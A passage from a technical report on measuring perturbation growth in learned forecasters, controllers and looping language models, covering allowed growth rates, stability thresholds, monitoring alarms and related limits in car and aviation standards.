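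This also limits the paper's mathematical guarantee that a repeating input leads to one stable cycle if the memory stays in a contracting region. As evidence of such a region, the paper reports that the eigenvalues of the local dynamics indicated decay at all 50 points along one agent's cycle. But that calculation left out the inputs, and eigenvalues at separate points don't prove contraction when the Jacobian changes from step to step, as the alternating matrices in the first section show.

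Developers can also discourage perturbation growth while they train a controller. In 2024, Young and Pugeault proposed a penalty based on Lyapunov exponents for deep reinforcement learning. Like a penalty on the spectral radius, it doesn't by itself limit the peak gain.

### Comparing a model with its reference

A growth rate is easier to judge next to one from a reference system. For a forecaster, the reference is the real system or a trusted simulation of it. For a controller, it can be the same machine without control or with an existing controller. The tester runs the same experiment on both:

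1. Start the model and the reference from the same states, chosen from the conditions of intended use.
2. Apply the same perturbations to both, in at least two sizes. One should match the errors expected in use, and another should be much smaller.
3. Convert the outputs to the same variables and resolution, then measure the same distance at the same times.
4. Use the same random draws within each pair of runs, and repeat some pairs on different hardware or at a different numerical precision.
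5. Compare the gains at every step for each perturbation size, and check that the deviations appear in the same places.

Each step guards against an error that the weather studies illustrate. Pangu would have looked nearly right if it had been tested only with realistic perturbations. Numerical noise in FourCastNet could have been mistaken for weather without the change of processor. The maps show whether a model that matches the reference's overall growth also puts the uncertainty in the right region.

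For a controller, the comparison is used instead to measure how much control reduces a deviation. If an uncontrolled machine has a gain of 5 after two seconds and the controlled one has a gain of 0.5, the controller has reduced the deviation tenfold. With a gain of 2, the deviation would still grow, but less than it would without the controller. The untrained networks in the maze study are a weaker reference, because comparing the trained agents with them shows that training made the agents more stable, but not how stable they need to be.

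A reference model can be wrong, or it can take too much computing time to run often or for long. The most detailed ICON experiment took 1.3 million processor-core hours, compared with 16 for each Pangu experiment, so Selz and Craig could run only five three-day forecasts. After 72 hours, the deviation in one of their two versions of ICON was about twice as large as in the other, so an AI model that differed from either version by that much would not necessarily be wrong.

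Forecasters can compare past ensembles with what happened, since they can't perturb a copy of the real atmosphere. Over many dates, the typical spread should be about as large as the typical error of the ensemble's average forecast. This comparison detects overconfidence directly and doesn't need a simulation, but it covers only initial errors of the size found in current observations.

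## Setting a deployment limit

An *amplification threshold* is a stated gain or growth rate above which a system counts as unfit for a particular use. Without one, a measured gain isn't enough to judge whether a model is fit for that use. Deriving the threshold requires three numbers: the largest tolerable deviation Δ, the size δ of the errors expected in use, and the number of steps K that the system runs.

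### From a tolerance to an allowed gain

For a single error, the gain has to stay at or below Δ/δ at every step. If deviations grow at a constant rate, the largest allowed rate is

λ = ln(Δ/δ) / K.

An error of 0.01 can grow by a factor of 50 before it reaches a tolerance of 0.5. Over 200 steps, this allows a growth rate of at most ln(50)/200 ≈ 0.0196, or about 2% a step. The formula has the same form as Goyal's labelling threshold, but here the factor of 50 comes from the application.

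Solving the formula for time gives the longest acceptable run, ln(Δ/δ)/λ. *Predictability*, a review of how far ahead one can forecast chaotic systems, calls this the predictability time. At a growth rate of 0.05, a single error of 0.01 stays tolerable for about 78 steps. Making the error ten times smaller extends the run only to 124 steps, while halving the growth rate instead doubles it from 78 to 156.

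Many systems make a new error at every step. If each error has size δ and pushes in the same direction, the deviation after n steps is

δ × (exp(λn) − 1) / (exp(λ) − 1).

At a growth rate of 0.05, this stays below 0.5 for only about 25 steps. The table uses the same error and tolerance.

| Growth rate per step | Steps with a single error | Steps with the same error at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 39 | 18 |
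| 0.05 | 78 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 195 | 34 |
| 0 | No limit | 50 |
| −0.01 | No limit | 68 |
| −0.02 | No limit | 230 |
| −0.03 | No limit | No limit |

For a 200-step run to stay within tolerance, deviations can therefore grow by about 2% a step after a single error, but must shrink by about 2% a step if the error recurs at every step. A miscalibrated sensor causes a recurring error, so a tester who applied the single-error limit to a system with such a sensor could approve it even though it exceeds its tolerance after 35 steps.

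Independent random errors partly cancel. If each has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the growth rate is 0.05, three times the standard deviation of the total error stays within the tolerance for 34 steps.

### Why a limit on the average rate isn't enough

An average over a whole run can hide temporary growth. The two-by-two example has a negative growth rate over 100 steps, yet its gain reaches almost four during the run. The limit therefore has to apply to the gain at every step.

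An average over states can hide the worst ones. In the "lift" demonstrations that Goyal tested, the median growth rate of 0.015 would enlarge an error 1.4-fold if it held for 24 steps. But one state in twenty had a rate of 0.184 or more, which would enlarge the error at least 80-fold over the same 24 steps.

Growth also varies during a run. *Predictability* illustrates this with the Lorenz system. An error took an average of 10.8 time units to reach the tolerance with one choice of parameters (standard deviation 1.8) and 8.2 units with another (standard deviation 4.4). In both cases the exponent times the average time is about 9.7, so the simple formula describes the averages well. But with the second choice, a run one standard deviation below the average reaches the tolerance in less than half the average time.

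Suppose the logarithm of the gain rises by 0.01 a step on average, about half the allowed 0.0196, with independent fluctuations of 0.1 a step. The typical gain after 200 steps is 7.4, but about 12% of runs exceed a gain of 50 at some point. Keeping that share to 1% would require an average rise below about 0.002 a step. This calculation assumes a bell curve, which *Predictability* describes as a good approximation only for moderate fluctuations, so it can't support a claim about events as rare as one run in a million.

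The growth rate can also depend on the size of the error. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* measures how long errors of each size take to grow by a fixed factor, then adds up the times. If errors grow at a rate of 0.05 per step between 0.01 and 0.1, but only 0.02 between 0.1 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 reaches a tolerance of 0.5 after about 126 steps. Using 0.05 throughout would give about 78 steps.

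A limit on the exponent can also reject a safe system. *Predictability* describes two planets and a small asteroid. The asteroid moves chaotically, so the whole system has a positive exponent, even though the planets' paths stay predictable for a very long time. In a simplified model, the chaotic part starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ and affects the regular part only through a coupling of 10⁻⁵. Judging by the exponent, the error would reach 0.5 after about 32 steps. In the regular part, however, the error soon grows only with the square root of time, and at that pace it would take billions of steps to reach 0.5. The tester should therefore measure the gain in the part of the state that matters to the application.

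### Allowing for uncertainty and untested inputs

A cautious test uses a high percentile of the expected errors for δ and the longest permitted run for K. It also compares the limit with the upper end of the measured rate's confidence interval, not with the estimate itself. In Goyal's "lift" demonstrations, the standard error for eight runs was typically 0.0076. With that uncertainty, a state would need a measured rate below about 0.005 to meet a limit of 0.0196 with 95% confidence. States with unclear results need more runs before they can count as having passed.

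The number of states tested also affects how tightly the tester can bound the share that exceed the limit. If none of 300 randomly drawn states exceeds it, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such states do. Lowering the 1% to 0.1% takes about 3,000 states, again with none over the limit. Neither bound applies to states from other conditions.

For untested inputs, the developer can prove a bound over a stated range, or make the system stop when an input falls outside the tested conditions. If someone might choose the inputs to cause harm, the limit should apply to the largest gain from the input sequence to the output.

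### The smallest perturbation that changes the regime

Some perturbations do lasting harm without growing in the ordinary sense, because they push a system into another stable pattern of behaviour. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths, 2015) proposes measuring the size of the smallest perturbation that can do this, called the *stability threshold*. It is the shortest distance from the system's normal regime to the edge of its *basin of attraction*, the set of states from which the system returns to that regime.

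They find the threshold in two stages:

1. Move away from the normal regime until the system no longer returns, then narrow down the point where this changes.
2. Move along the edge of the basin, always towards the normal regime, until no nearby point on the edge is closer.

The second stage can end at a point that is closest only locally, so the search is repeated from different starting points and the shortest distance is kept. Each search finds a real way out of the basin, so the result can overestimate the true threshold but not underestimate it.

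A limit on how far small errors can spread during a run can't replace measuring the stability threshold, which is the largest single disturbance the system can recover from. For example, the one-unit network tanh(1.5h) would meet almost any growth limit near its resting point at 0.859, yet a single push of more than 0.859 towards zero makes it settle at the opposite resting point.

The threshold for a single push is too high a limit for repeated pushes. If the same network is pushed 0.2 towards zero at every step, it crosses zero after nine steps, and any constant push above about 0.14 will eventually make it cross. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015) notes that repeated perturbations can make a system wander around its basin. The distance from its current state to the edge then matters more than the distance from its resting point to the edge.

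Random perturbations are a poor way to find the threshold. Klinshov and colleagues estimate that, for perturbations slightly larger than the threshold, the share that leave the basin is proportional to

(size − threshold)^((N−1)/2),

where N is the number of dimensions. With 101 dimensions, halving the excess over the threshold makes an escape about 10¹⁵ times rarer. An attacker who knows the right direction doesn't face these odds.

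Random tests can even suggest the wrong direction for the smallest push that could disrupt a system. In a pendulum model that resembles a generator in a power grid, that push changed from positive to negative as the driving force increased. But random negative pushes were still less likely than positive ones to disrupt the system at every driving force tested.

Klinshov and colleagues estimate that the risk of missing a closer point on the basin's edge falls quickly with each additional search. But each search has to start from a randomly chosen point outside the basin, and such points are extremely rare in high dimensions when the perturbation is barely above the threshold. Their method also assumes that the edge is smooth, which may not hold for a model that chooses tokens or discrete actions. Their largest example was a network of 100 simple units.

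For text, Kaplanski's half-effect dose of about 40 tokens is not a stability threshold, because a shorter text might be enough in some runs.

A system can stay in its basin and still take too long to recover. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) therefore proposes measuring the smallest perturbation from which a system does not return within a set time. This measure suits a deployment limit because it includes the running time. *Resilience Analysis for Competing Populations* (2019) notes that a change in a system's parameters can move the edge of the basin, so the measurement has to be repeated when conditions change. For example, a model update or a heavier load on a robot's arm could make a previously safe perturbation dangerous.

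### What to do when a system exceeds the limit

The simplest response is to shorten the run. At a growth rate of 0.05 with an error at every step, the run would have to end after 25 steps. This works only if the next run starts without the old deviation. A model that continues from its own last output carries the deviation into the next run.

Resetting the model to a known state removes the deviation but also erases what the model has learned during the run. For a language model that works in a loop, a reset can remove an injected sentence along with the instructions and results needed for the task.

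More frequent replanning isn't always better. Goyal suggests that a robot that plans in very short chunks could repeatedly go through the initial phase of fast error growth. Suppose each new plan introduces an error of 0.01, which grows 2.5-fold within six steps and then stays constant. One 24-step plan ends with a deviation of 0.025, while four six-step plans can reach 0.1 if their errors add up and the policy doesn't correct them. Goyal's tests introduced only one error per run, so they don't show whether frequent replanning has this effect.

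New observations can remove part of the deviation without erasing the model's memory. The less accurate they are, the more often they have to arrive. In the example with a growth rate of 0.05 and an error of 0.01 at every step, perfect observations would have to correct the state every 25 steps. The interval falls to 20 steps if each correction leaves an error of 0.05, and to 11 steps if it leaves an error of 0.2. Alternatively, a controller could remove about 7% of the deviation at every step, if its measurements are accurate enough.

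*Predictability* shows that the information needed for such corrections is proportional to the growth rate. Reducing an error from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 5.6 bits for each number corrected. A single error needs this correction every 78 steps at a growth rate of 0.05, and every 39 steps at 0.1.

Retraining can lower the growth rate, but it can also change the model's behaviour in states that previously passed, so the developer has to repeat the whole test. Retraining is the right response when corrections can't arrive often enough. If observations are available only every 50 steps, for example, the developer would have to reduce either the growth rate from 0.05 to zero or the error at each step from 0.01 to about 0.0023. If neither is possible, the developer shouldn't use the system for that task.

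### Monitoring a system in use

A deployed system usually has no unperturbed copy to measure its deviation against. Running a second copy doubles the computation, and both copies would react the same way to a faulty shared sensor. With random sampling, the copies can also diverge without a perturbation, as about 35% of the undisturbed pairs did in Kaplanski's main experiment. At that rate, an alarm triggered by disagreement would go off in about a third of normal runs.

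Comparing the model's predictions with later observations doesn't require a twin, but the alarm must go off early enough for someone to react. At a growth rate of 0.05 with an error at every step, a deviation of 0.25, half the tolerance of 0.5, reaches the tolerance in about nine steps. An alarm set at 0.25 is therefore too late if the machine takes 15 steps to stop safely.

Even rare false alarms add up over a long run. If an alarm has a 0.1% chance of going off falsely at each step, about 18% of 200-step runs will have at least one false alarm. Raising the alarm threshold reduces this share but leaves less time to react and causes more missed cases.

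An alarm could instead try to recognise dangerous states before an error occurs. Goyal's predictor did this with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.94 on demonstrations and the policies' own runs. AUROC is the chance that the predictor rates a random unstable state as riskier than a random stable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These scores exclude states in the deadband, which made up most of the data over 24 steps. A robot in use would encounter those states, so the scores don't show how often the predictor would give a false alarm.

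The number of unstable states also affects how useful an alarm is. Suppose an alarm detects 80% of unstable states and wrongly flags 20% of the others. The table applies these rates to 1,000 states from two of Goyal's tasks.

| | Lift | Open cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable states | 211 | 32 |
| Detected | 169 | 26 |
| Missed | 42 | 6 |
| False alarms | 158 | 194 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 52% | 12% |

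Such a monitor could still be useful in the second task if an alarm only makes the robot take another look, because a false alarm then does little harm. But an alarm would be a poor reason to stop the robot each time.

Operators could also watch for slower recovery from perturbations, which often precedes a sudden change of regime. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025) caution in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* that many theoretical and practical problems make this warning sign hard to use on real systems. Basin size does not always give a warning either. In their predator-prey model, the share of starting states that led to coexistence stayed well above zero until coexistence suddenly became impossible.

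### Limits in standards and practice

The closest rules found are for cars and aircraft, and they limit related quantities rather than the growth of a perturbation while a learned model runs. It is unclear whether any AI law, AI standard, developer's safety framework or published deployment uses such a growth limit.

The rule for cars concerns *string stability*. In a line of cars that each react to the one in front, a small change in speed should not grow as it passes down the line. If each car enlarges the change by 10%, it is 2.6 times as large after ten cars. The gain is calculated the same way as it is over time, with each car counting as one step.

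UN Regulation 171 covers systems that help a driver steer and control speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists maintaining string stability among the aims of an amendment to the regulation. According to a United Nations notice (2025), the amendment became binding on 26 September 2025 for all contracting parties that apply the regulation.

Earlier cars on the market amplified disturbances. Piccoli, Work and their co-authors tested adaptive cruise control in seven 2018 models over more than 1,200 miles, fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour, and found that all seven were string unstable. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, warn that this amplification increases fuel consumption and threatens safety when cars follow one another closely.

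Aviation has long used a different kind of limit, the stability margin. SAE International's standard for the flight controls of piloted military aircraft includes a table of required gain and phase margins. A gain margin is the factor by which the feedback strength can change before the aircraft becomes unstable, and a phase margin is the additional lag it can tolerate. These margins measure the distance from instability, so they don't directly limit the size of a temporary deviation.

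### The case for and against limits

To set a limit, developers must state the tolerable deviation, the expected error and the running time before they see the results. Others can then check the system against that limit. The cruise-control tests show that they can do so even without access to the software, since the researchers treated each car's controller as a black box.

The main objection is that the result depends on choices that have little to do with the system. Rescaling one coordinate removes the peak in the two-by-two example, and Goyal's shorter window more than triples the share of unstable "lift" states. If developers can choose the distance measure and the window after the test, they can often find a combination that passes. The limit should therefore specify both, along with the perturbation sizes to test.

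Slow perturbation growth doesn't make an output correct. Kaplanski notes that a false claim can be perfectly stable if a language model keeps repeating it. A strict limit can also favour models that behave wrongly, for example in weather forecasting, where small differences should grow. A model that ignores its inputs and always gives the same answer has a gain of zero, so it would pass any growth limit.
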